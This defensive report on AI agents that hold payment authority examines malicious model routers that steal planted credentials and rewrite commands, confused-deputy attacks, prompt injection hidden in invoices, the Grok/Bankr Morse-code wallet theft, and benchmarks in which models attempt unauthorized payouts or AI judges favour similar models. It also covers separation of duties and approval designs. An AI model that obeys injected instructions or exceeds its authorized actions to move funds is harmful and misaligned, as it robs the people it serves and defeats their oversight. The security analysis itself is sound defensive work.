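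In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by planting credentials and watching what happened to them. They studied routers, services that relay an agent's requests to AI models. People use routers to reach several models with one key, to save money, or to get access in places where a provider doesn't sell directly. A router decrypts each request before passing it on, so it can read any key that appears in the conversation and change the commands that come back from the model.

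The researchers bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They tested each router with a coding agent in an isolated environment, ran every command that came back, and watched for unexpected connections or file changes. The requests also exposed decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud service and the private key of an Ethereum wallet. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the breakdown from the full paper.

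| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router changed a command so that the agent would run an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used a planted Amazon credential after it passed through the router | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft from the wallet, which held less than $50, is the closest match to the example business. One theft among 400 free routers is too few to give a reliable rate, and a more patient thief might have ignored so small a sum and waited for a larger one. The count of 17 is probably low for a similar reason. The researchers counted a cloud credential only if somebody used it in a way they could trace, so they would have missed a router that saved a copy to use later.

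The zeros for paid routers are weak evidence that these routers are safer. If they led to misuse of the Amazon credential as often as free ones (4.25%), a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out private services for large companies, so its percentages can't be applied to the whole industry.

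Some of the malicious routers were also hard to catch in a short test. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another interfered only when an agent was running without human confirmation on a project written in Rust or Go.

An honest router can also expose its users, because it may buy its own access from another router. Customers see only the first company in the chain. To find out what happens further along, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and messaging groups. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure usage, and the key's owner could read the traffic from several coding sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone unrelated had reused the key.

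The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as bait. Other people soon sent about 2 billion tokens of traffic through them. This traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions, whose users had probably never heard of the relays. A thief running the same relays could have collected those credentials without breaking into any of the users' computers.

The team then tested some defences on artificial examples. A filter that allowed downloads only from approved websites, and installations only from an approved list of packages, blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless ones. The filter failed every time when the attacker knew about it and put the malicious code on an approved website. Filtering the commands that come back also cannot protect a key that was already sent in the request. The example business would have to keep its private key out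 of anything the agent reads or sends, for instance by having a separate program sign the payments.

That would stop a router from copying the key, but the router could still change what the agent does. In 401 of the 440 sessions that reached the bait relays, the agent was running commands without asking anyone for approval. If such an agent can also request payments, a changed command could make it send money to a stranger. The payment would carry a valid signature even though nobody had stolen the key.

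## Can the authority be abused without stealing the key?

An attacker who can influence a program may not need to steal its key, because the program can use the key for them. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to act for them.

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates written code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the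 name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The customer did not steal a password, and the permission check worked as designed. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources". The customer gave it permission to write the customer's own files, and Tymshare gave it permission to write in the home directory. When the compiler asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which permission it was using, so the system accepted either. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but it became unsafe when the staff gave the compiler the extra permission.

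Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two permissions, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and grant access to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because customers would not have one.

### An agent that reads invoices

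The example business's agent reads contractors' invoices and can sign payments from a wallet holding $200,000. Contractors have no authority over that wallet, but one could use the agent's authority to take the money by putting a prompt injection in an invoice. The invoice and the owner's instructions both reach the model as text, so the agent could follow the injected instructions and send the balance elsewhere.

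Checking who asked for the payment may not catch this. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it uses a resource that it may access but the user who started the task may not. For example, an employee might get a company's agent to reveal everyone's salaries. In the example business, though, the owner started the task and is allowed to move the whole balance. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the compiler's difficulty in the older problem was whose authority to use, whereas an agent may be wrong about what its owner intended.

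The authority can be abused even if the key is well hidden. Someone could use an invoice to trick the agent into requesting a transfer of $200,000, even with the kind of wallet service Base recommends, which keeps the key out of the agent's sight.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists stealing a credential and manipulating an agent that holds one as separate threats. They also need different responses. Switching off a manipulated agent stops it, but replacing its key does not, because the agent will read the next invoice the same way it read the last.

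The software that connects a model to its tools often lets the error through as well. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of two general toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the operator has authorized the amount or recipient in a request. In one test, the simulated model output was a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out because the request named a real tool and had the right format.

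### Grok and Bankr

On May 4, 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI model that answers questions on the social network X. The wallet had been created by Bankr, a service that lets people send and trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

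BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI, the company that develops Grok, administered this wallet. Grok's public account was in effect the credential for the money, and because Grok uses that account to reply to strangers, they could influence what it posted.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from surrounding posts because the attacker's message has disappeared. The message contained Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply as a payment order addressed to Bankr's bot. Because the order came from the account that controlled the wallet, the bot sent the tokens.

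Translating Morse code is an ordinary task for Grok, and Bankr was right that the reply came from Grok's account. But Bankr wrongly treated anything the account posted as a decision to spend money. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent with few permissions passes on a forged message and a more powerful agent acts on it without checking the sender's authority.

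The wallet's permissions had also grown before the theft. Holding a Bankr Club membership NFT (a unique token on a blockchain) expanded what the wallet could transfer. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the NFT to Grok's wallet, whereas CryptoSlate says the attacker found it there. If the attacker sent it, the design had a second flaw. People can generally send a token to an address without the recipient's agreement, so a stranger could have expanded the wallet's permissions.

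Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, in which one model passes malicious instructions to another. The developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. Routine use would not have revealed the omission, because ordinary payment orders would have worked just as well without the block.

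Bankr says it does not hold private keys, but according to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages them. Who held this wallet's key may affect who is responsible for the loss, but the attack would have worked either way because it did not involve stealing the key.

#### How much did the wallet lose?

Reports put the loss at $150,000 to $200,000, a range that also appears in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). They all give the same number of tokens, 3 billion, so they probably used different prices. A price of $0.00005 a token gives $150,000, and about $0.000067 gives $200,000. The best single figure is about $174,000, the value at the time of the transfer according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately and may have received less, because a large,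 sudden sale tends to push the price down.

Bankr said about 80% of the funds were returned, which leaves roughly $35,000 missing at the $174,000 valuation. Some reports described the remainder as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's account, called it theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members of the token's community had obtained his personal details.

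#### What did Bankr change?

After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok's account. BeInCrypto also reports that Bankr introduced optional controls to restrict which internet addresses can use an API key, give API keys narrower permissions, and stop Bankr from acting on X replies. But CryptoSlate says account owners already had these controls. A copy of Bankr's documentation from April 8 supports this for the API keys, since it describes address restrictions and read-only keys.

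The API key controls would probably have made no difference, because the order came through a public reply. Turning off payments from X replies would have stopped it, but the wallet had no administrator at xAI, so it is unclear who would have turned them off.

A more important protection is a limit that applies by default. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. A May 14 copy of Bankr's developer documentation lists the same limits and says that they apply to orders from every source and that an API key cannot change them. The documentation doesn't say whether the theft prompted the limits. An attacker limited to $500 a day would have needed 348 days to take $174,000.

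### AIXBT: an intruder at the controls

An agent can also make an unauthorized payment because an intruder has taken over its owner's controls. In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent an attacker about 55 ETH (Ethereum's own coin), worth about $100,000. The case looks like Grok's at first because the payment followed two malicious prompts.

However, the bot's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. The intruder had reached the dashboard that controlled the bot and issued the prompts from there. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* also attributes the loss to unauthorized dashboard access, and adds that the operators changed keys and upgraded security afterwards. The Block thought the episode could have been either an exploit or a scam.

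If the maintainer is right, the orders came through the owner's dashboard, so even a model that never confused its owner's instructions with a stranger's might have sent the money. Better protection for the dashboard would have helped, as it would have for the METR researcher whose control page had a broken login. A limit that the dashboard could not override would also have helped.

### The AgentKit disclosure

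In February 2026 a researcher reported a similar weakness in AgentKit, Coinbase's toolkit for building agents that can use wallets. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an agent built with the toolkit could complete a payment chosen by the model without a built-in step for a person to confirm it. The researcher demonstrated this by moving 0.00005 ETH on a test network, where coins have no real value.

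By x402warden's account, Coinbase validated the finding, paid a $2,000 reward and rated it medium severity. x402warden disagreed because transfers were only part of the risk. The agent could also grant almost unlimited token allowances and use SSH to run commands on other computers. An attacker who could direct the agent might therefore reach far more than the wallet's current balance. x402warden also found that AgentKit's component for x402 payments included a warning about bypassing confirmation, but the wallet components did not.

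The demonstration proves less than the title suggests. x402warden gave the payment order to the agent as a message from its user, and an agent should pay when its user asks. The test showed that there was no check between the model and the wallet, but not that text in an invoice or on a web page could trigger a payment.

It probably could have, at least with the model in the demonstration, GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from OpenAI. In a benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, GPT-4o mini attempted an unauthorized action in every trial where the planted text presented the action as part of the user's task. It also attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials of a simulated payment service.

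A medium rating is defensible for a toolkit, since the damage depends on how a developer uses it. An agent that reads only its owner's messages and holds $20 poses little risk. The example business would have faced much more risk if it had built its agent the same way, because its agent reads strangers' invoices and can spend $200,000.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios when it was tested as a browser agent. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's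 most robust model to date on an external benchmark of injections hidden in material an agent reads.

OpenAI's figures from October 2026 are also high. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection, the kind an invoice could carry. The indirect score means a failure rate of 2.87%. The companies' tests use different attacks, so these results do not establish that one model is safer than another.

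PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is less reassuring. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a business would also face attackers looking for them.

How much a business benefits from progress depends on which model it buys. In the benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, 15 leading models attempted unauthorized actions in an average of 18.9% of trials, compared with 60.3% for 12 cheaper models. One leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made no such attempts. These rates measure attempts, since the test environment blocked any real harm. A business that runs its agent all day has an incentive to choose a cheaper model, but may then lose much of the protection suggested by the leading models' results.

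The wording of an attack can matter as much as the choice of model. In the same research, the model GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorized action in 28.3% of trials when the planted text was crude, and in every trial when the text made the action look necessary for the task. A model that does well against obvious attacks can therefore still be unsafe when an attack is carefully written into an invoice.

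#### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2.87%, that chance passes 25% after 10 attempts and 50% after 24.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Gray Swan's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how inaccurate the formula can be.

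| Attempts | Success rate in the test | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for 10 attempts but greatly overstates the risk at 100, perhaps because some situations resist every attack tried. The failure rate still rose from 4.7% on the first attempt to 63% against a persistent attacker. The later Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and, by the 200th, 78.6% without additional safeguards or 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a score from one setting may be a poor guide to the risk in another.

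A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would face, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all of them about 5% of the time. Attackers will also look for whatever the testers missed rather than choose at random.

#### The cost of one failure

For the example business, the cost of a failure depends on how much money the agent can reach. Suppose an attacker makes 15 attempts and a single success takes all of that money. The table uses the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and adds a hypothetical model that fails one-fortieth as often as Opus 5.

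| Chance that the attacker succeeds | Expected loss if the agent can reach $200,000 | Expected loss if it can reach $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $11,000 | $275 |
| 2.0% | $4,000 | $100 |
| 0.05% | $100 | $2.50 |

Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cuts the expected loss by almost two-thirds. Limiting the agent to the $5,000 set aside for payouts cuts it by 97.5%, as much as the hypothetical model would. The business can do both. These figures only illustrate scale, because a success in Gray Swan's test is not the same as emptying a wallet, and nobody knows how many serious attempts a small business will face in a year.

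Attackers have little reason to stop at one business. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If an attacker made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 businesses like this one, and had a 2% chance of succeeding against each business, there would be 20 thefts on average, worth $4 million if every agent could reach $200,000. The actual number could vary widely, because businesses that use the same model are likely to share its weaknesses. One set of messages might fail everywhere, while another might empty hundreds of wallets in a day.

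OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A business with only a few thousand dollars at stake might accept the remaining risk. If the agent could move $200,000, the business would need a check that still works when the model is wrong, such as a spending limit the agent cannot change or approval from a second party who has not read the same invoice.

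## How does separation of duties work when a program does the work?

Separation of duties is an old accounting safeguard against dishonest clerks. It means that no single party can both start and complete a sensitive action, such as a payment. Under this rule, the agent in the example business could request a payment but could not send it until another party approved. Text planted in an invoice might still make the agent request a $200,000 transfer, but the theft would fail unless the other party also approved it.

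### Where the rule comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that a lock with two keys had a use in computing. Banks already used the idea for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces used it for nuclear weapons, which fire only if two people give the correct command. They also set out least privilege, the rule that each program or person gets only the permissions its task needs. This rule limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to inspect after a misuse.

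A business can fully follow least privilege without separating any duties. An agent whose only job is to pay contractors needs permission to pay them, so it may both decide on a payment and send it. Separation of duties takes one of those steps away from the agent, even though it could do both.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought separation of duties from accounting into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time were designed mainly to keep secrets from people without clearance, but Clark and Wilson argued that companies worry more about fraud and error in their records. In their purchasing example, different employees authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment, so no single employee can pay an invented supplier.

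Some of their rules suit an agent surprisingly well. One rule treats data from outside the system, such as an invoice, as untrusted until a certified procedure has either turned it into a proper record or rejected it. Another bars anyone who certifies a procedure, or changes the list of people who may run it, from running it. The paper prompted a three-day workshop in October 1987, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

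US federal agencies now work from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards. Under control AC-5, an organisation lists the duties that need separating and sets its systems' permissions to match. NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Control AC-6, on least privilege, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", so it covers an agent.

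AC-5, by contrast, refers to the duties of individuals. Two programs that one administrator can rewrite are a poor substitute for two people, because one person still controls both steps. For especially sensitive actions, the catalogue offers a stricter control that requires approval from two authorized people. NIST suggests rotating these people to make collusion harder, and warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency. A minor update in August 2025 did not change AC-5 or AC-6. A separate NIST project is adapting the catalogue to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems.

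### How a bank releases a payment

In a bank's payments office, one employee, often called the maker, enters the amount, the recipient's account and the reason for the payment. The payment waits in a queue until another employee, the checker, logs in with different credentials, compares the entry with the original instruction, and releases or rejects it. The software doesn't let the same login enter and release a payment. Some banks also require the checker to retype the amount, so that glancing at the screen is not enough. Later, somebody who did neither job compares the bank's records with the statement from whoever holds the money.

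Tarleton's *AC-5*, a Texas university's version of the NIST control, also requires the university's financial systems to ensure that different people authorize a payment and enter the transaction.

People need not do the same jobs every day. A small office might let each employee enter some payments and release others, as long as nobody does both for the same payment. This form of the rule is dynamic because the system has to record who did what. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice that could not be enforced using the US military's security criteria alone. They also examine a widely used product for financial transactions that separates duties sensibly but breaks some of Clark and Wilson's rules, so a business can apparently separate duties usefully without following every rule in their model.

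The maker and checker protect a bank against one dishonest or careless employee, but much less against an outsider who can log in as either of them.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

On the evening of February 4, 2016, intruders at Bangladesh's central bank began sending orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out almost $1 billion of the country's reserves, and stole $81 million.

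According to a criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice, the preparations began more than a year earlier. The intruders emailed the bank's employees fake job applications with links that may have carried malware. Once inside the network, they moved to the computers that handled SWIFT messages, where they could impersonate employees authorized to create and send them.

Lincoln Daily News' *SWIFT warns customers of multiple cyber fraud cases* reports that in most of the cases SWIFT described, the attackers had valid credentials for operators who could create and approve messages. To the receiving bank, a message sent with those credentials looks as if one person created it and another checked and approved it.

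Bangladesh Bank may not have had even that much separation. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank's inefficiency, neglect led to reserve heist* describes an official inquiry whose report the government had not published. The inquiry found that an assistant director left the office at 8:03 pm, and that somebody used his login between 8:36 pm and 3:59 am to send 35 messages ordering transfers of $951 million. If that account is complete, one login was enough to draft and send a message, and the intruders did not need to impersonate a second approver.

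The bank required a hardware token as well as staff passwords for a transfer, but somebody had left the token plugged into the server, according to Oman Observer's *Bangladesh doubts insiders' role in bank job*. At least six officials shared responsibility for the token, and nobody could say who had left it there. Storing a token securely makes its holder harder to impersonate, but it doesn't separate duties if the same person also holds the password.

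The bank's computers were not well separated either. The inquiry found that a new link in August 2015 let any computer on the bank's local network send SWIFT messages, according to The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Prothom Alo reports that there were about 5,000 of these computers. The intruders' software recorded keystrokes and screenshots, so it could probably have captured a second official's password too.

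The intruders also hid the evidence. Bangladesh Bank relied on automatic printouts of its SWIFT messages, and the malware interfered with printed confirmations and the database that stored copies. Staff who came in on Friday, a holiday, could not get the printer to work and went home. On Saturday afternoon they disconnected the SWIFT server from the local network, the printer started again, and they discovered the theft.

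The New York Fed, which the intruders did not control, saved most of the money. It became suspicious of 30 of the 35 orders, and those 30 were worth about $850 million. A misspelling stopped another order, for $20 million, and the Fed paid the remaining four. Fed executive Richard Dzina said its staff "acted properly" because the hackers had valid credentials, according to Fortune (2016). The Fed also sent queries to Bangladesh Bank, but staff there could not read them while the SWIFT system was failing. A phone call to a known number might have reached the officials who were in the building on Friday morning.

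### Dividing a payment around an agent

The example business could divide control of its payouts among four parties. The agent proposes each payment, the owner approves it on a phone, and a small signing program executes it. Only a business partner may change the rules, such as who can approve payments and which addresses belong to contractors.

| Party | What it may do | What a thief gains by taking over this party alone |
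|---|---|---|
| Proposer (the agent) | Read invoices and submit an amount and a recipient | The chance to submit false requests, which the owner may reject |
| Approver (the owner) | Accept or reject a request, without altering it | The chance to accept a bad request, if the agent submits one |
| Executor (the signing program) | Sign a transfer that matches a request and its approval | All the money that its private key controls |
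| Rule-setter (the business partner) | Change the approvers and the list of contractors | The power to appoint a false proposer and approver, unless rule changes need a second approval |

Suppose a designer sends an invoice for $400. The agent reads it and submits a payment request. The owner's phone shows the designer's name and the amount, and the owner approves. The signing program checks that the approval matches the request, signs the transfer and records what it did. If hidden text in the invoice gets the agent to request $200,000 for a stranger instead, the owner sees that recipient and amount and can refuse.

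The signing program should be ordinary software with fixed rules. It never reads invoices, so nobody can use one to manipulate it. That makes it a safer place for the private key than the agent's server, but it is still the most valuable target in the table, because anyone who copies its key can move the money without the other three parties. The business could remove that weakness by requiring several keys for each transfer.

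Whoever sets the rules also needs oversight, because a partner who can appoint a new approver could appoint themselves. Similarly, O'Hara might be able to change who may change a file's access rule. The business can require the owner to confirm any change, or delay changes by a few days so that somebody has time to object.

### What makes the division real

Each party needs its own credential, and the signing program has to check which credential was used for each approval. It should reject an approval sent from the agent's login even if the message is otherwise valid. No party should be able to reset another's password, because that would effectively give it both credentials.

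The parties also need separate machines. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that any mechanism several users share can become a path between them, and they recommend sharing as little as possible. An approval program running on the agent's server shares almost everything with the agent. An intruder on that server could change what the program displays or click the approval button.

The approval must also come through a channel that the proposer cannot access. In *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) conclude that human approval reliably restrains an agent only if it comes through a trusted device outside the agent's control. For the example business, that rules out sending approval requests to the mailbox where the agent collects invoices.

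The earlier leak figures show how much these conditions matter. Suppose the agent runs on the payout server, which has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, and the owner approves payments on the office computer, which has a 3% chance. Also assume the agent can request up to $200,000, the owner never approves a false request, and the signing program is secure. If the agent could pay without approval, the expected loss would be 5% of $200,000, or $10,000 a year. With approval, a thief has to break into both machines. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both in a year is 0.15%, and the expected loss is $300 a year.

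The administrator's laptop from the earlier example can log in to both machines and has a 1% chance of being stolen. Including it raises the chance of losing the money to about 1.15% and the expected loss to about $2,300. The laptop accounts for almost nine-tenths of that expected loss. Adding a third or fourth approver would reduce the risk very little if the same laptop could log in to their machines as well.

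### Approving an exact payment

Separate machines do not help if the approval is vague. Suppose the owner's phone shows the prompt "Approve tonight's contractor payments?" The owner accepts, expecting to pay the designer $400. An intruder on the agent's server then changes the amount to $5,000 and the address to their own. The altered payment still has the owner's approval, because that approval didn't specify an amount or address.

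European Union law deals with this problem through a rule called dynamic linking, which applies to online payments through banks and payment companies. The rule is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical standards for payment security. The payer must see the amount and the payee. Approving the payment produces a code specific to both, and changing either makes the code invalid. The payment company may accept each code only once.

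The regulation also allows one approval for a batch of payments, with a code tied to the total and to the named payees. That would suit a business that pays several contractors every evening. But a code tied only to the total and the names would not stop an intruder from moving money from one contractor on the list to another. The business could prevent this by also tying the approval to each contractor's amount.

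A business that signs its own blockchain transfers has no payment company to apply the rule for it, but it can build the same protection. After the owner accepts, the owner's phone signs a message containing the amount, token, full address, expiry time and a number no other request has used. The signing program compares every field with the transfer it is about to sign, and the comparison fails if an intruder has changed even one digit.

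The phone must also show something a person can check. An Ethereum address is 42 characters long, and few people would notice if it were changed. It is better to show the contractor's name, taken from the list that only the business partner can edit. If the agent supplied both the name and the address, an intruder could label their own address as the designer's.

Token allowances need the same treatment, with the phone showing who may take the tokens and the maximum amount.

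Dynamic linking ensures that the business sends the payment the owner approved, but the owner can still approve a payment by mistake. If a fraudster convinces everyone that the designer's payment address has changed, the owner will see the right name and amount, but the money will go to the fraudster. The partner should therefore confirm any change of address with the designer, using a phone number the business already had, before updating the list.

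### Can a second AI model be the approver?

A second model could review every request in seconds, at any hour and at little cost. How much protection it adds depends on how often it fails on the same requests as the first. In the earlier example, an attacker who made 15 attempts against an agent with access to $200,000 had a 2% chance of success, for an expected loss of $4,000. Suppose a second model must also approve the payment.

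| Chance that the second model is fooled when the first is | Chance that both are fooled | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the models fail independently) | 0.04% | $80 |
| 25% | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| 50% | 1% | $2,000 |
| 100% (the models always fail together) | 2% | $4,000 |

The second model would be extremely valuable if its failures were independent of the first model's. If it were fooled in a quarter of the cases that fool the first, it would still cut the loss by three-quarters, but the remaining loss would be more than twelve times as high as with independent failures.

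Models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

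*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. That bias is worrying in an approver, whose job is to catch the proposer's mistakes.

Neither study measured how often two models accept the same planted invoice. The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so it does not belong in the table above. The studies suggest that the $80 figure, which assumes independent errors, is far too optimistic, but they don't show which of the other rows is closest.

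Buying the second model from a different company should help somewhat, but giving it different information probably helps more, because text hidden in an invoice can manipulate both models if both read it. The approver could check the proposed amount and recipient against the designer's contract and the hours the business recorded, without seeing the invoice. The signing program could also strip out any free text the agent attached to the request.

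Much of this checking does not require a model. A simple program can multiply hours by an agreed rate and compare the result with the request. A model is more useful for spotting oddities that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a designer billing for work on a project that ended in the spring.

An AI approver also gives attackers a new target. Mao and colleagues raise this concern about a protocol in which agents trade with each other and an "evaluator agent" decides whether to release the money. Anyone who can influence the evaluator can release the payment. The danger is smaller if the second model can only reject a request or pass it to a person, because an attacker who fooled the model would still have to get past the person. For the example business's $200,000 reserve, a second model makes sense as an extra filter but not as the only approver.

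Human approvers can share a mistake too. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million, mostly its own money. Three people had handled or approved the payment, using separate logins but looking at the same screen. A federal court in New York found that all three had misunderstood the same settings in the bank's software and believed they would keep the larger sum inside the bank. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022.

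### Do people read what they approve?

A more common worry is what security researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve. An owner who receives 50 harmless requests a day may soon accept the next one by reflex, and an attacker needs only one such approval.

There is good reason to worry that people will approve a program's requests carelessly or stop reviewing them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the permission requests they see. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are presumably harmless. But users who tire of the requests can also turn them off, and most of the coding sessions that reached Liu and colleagues' bait relays were running that way.

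But people do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. For malware and phishing warnings, the figure was about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Design and context evidently matter a good deal, and a warning that is usually a false alarm is easier to dismiss.

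Rare items are also easy to miss, even for people who are trying hard. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading payment requests is a different task, but an owner looking for one bad payment among thousands of good ones faces the same difficulty.

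The usual reply is to require approval only for unusual payments. EU payment law already allows something similar. A payer must go through full authentication to add a payee to a list of trusted recipients, but the payer's bank may then skip this step for payments to that payee. Mao and colleagues describe a comparable arrangement as "supervised" autonomy, in which an agent makes pre-approved kinds of payment within strict limits and people handle the exceptions.

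In the example business, the designer's usual monthly bill could go through without the owner's approval. The owner would see a request only if the recipient was new, the address had changed or the amount did not match the contract. With fewer requests, the owner has more time to check each one. A larger share of them will also be bad, which should make the bad ones easier to spot.

This only works if the agent does not decide what counts as unusual. An agent that has followed instructions in an invoice could describe a payment to a stranger as routine. The business partner should therefore define what is unusual, and the signing program should apply that definition to the amount and address rather than to the agent's description.

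A patient thief can also stay within the definition. The false $100 invoices described earlier would look ordinary if they came from a contractor already on the list, so the owner would never see a request. Checking a random sample of ordinary payments would give the business some chance of catching them. Airports also insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that their staff examine. Similarly, the business partner could occasionally send the owner a false request, with the signing program set to refuse it even if the owner approves it.

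No person can usefully approve the agent's price lookups, which cost $0.02 each and may number in the thousands. If those payments go out without approval, something else has to limit their total.

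## How do spending limits and narrow permissions cap the loss?

A spending limit can cap the total cost of the price lookups without anyone approving each one. If the example business's agent makes 3,000 lookups a day at $0.02 each, it spends $60. With a limit of $100 a day, an agent caught in a loop can waste only another $40 before the payments stop.

Narrow permissions can restrict whom a key can pay, which token it can move and how long it works. Like spending limits, they work even when an attack goes undetected. A $100 limit applies whether the agent has a bug, has followed an instruction hidden in an invoice, or has lost its key to a thief.

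### What each limit stops

A $500 cap on each payment prevents anyone from taking $200,000 at once, and it blocks a $40,000 payment by an agent that misreads $400.00. But a program can send 400 payments of $500 in a few minutes, so the business also needs a cap per period, such as $2,000 a day for contractors.

An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted recipients or actions, and the system refuses everything else. If the payout key can pay only the contractors on a list, a thief who copies it can send money only to them, and gains nothing unless the thief is one of them or can get their own address onto the list. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in their filter for malicious commands, which failed when the attacker used an approved website.

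Allowlists work better for contractors than for data sellers, because the agent may find a new seller every day. The business could allow payouts only to listed recipients and rely on the $100 daily cap to limit spending on lookups.

A business can also limit a key by asset and by action. A payout key needs permission to send USDC, but not to move other tokens or grant token allowances. A thief who gets the key could use any extra permission, even one the business never uses.

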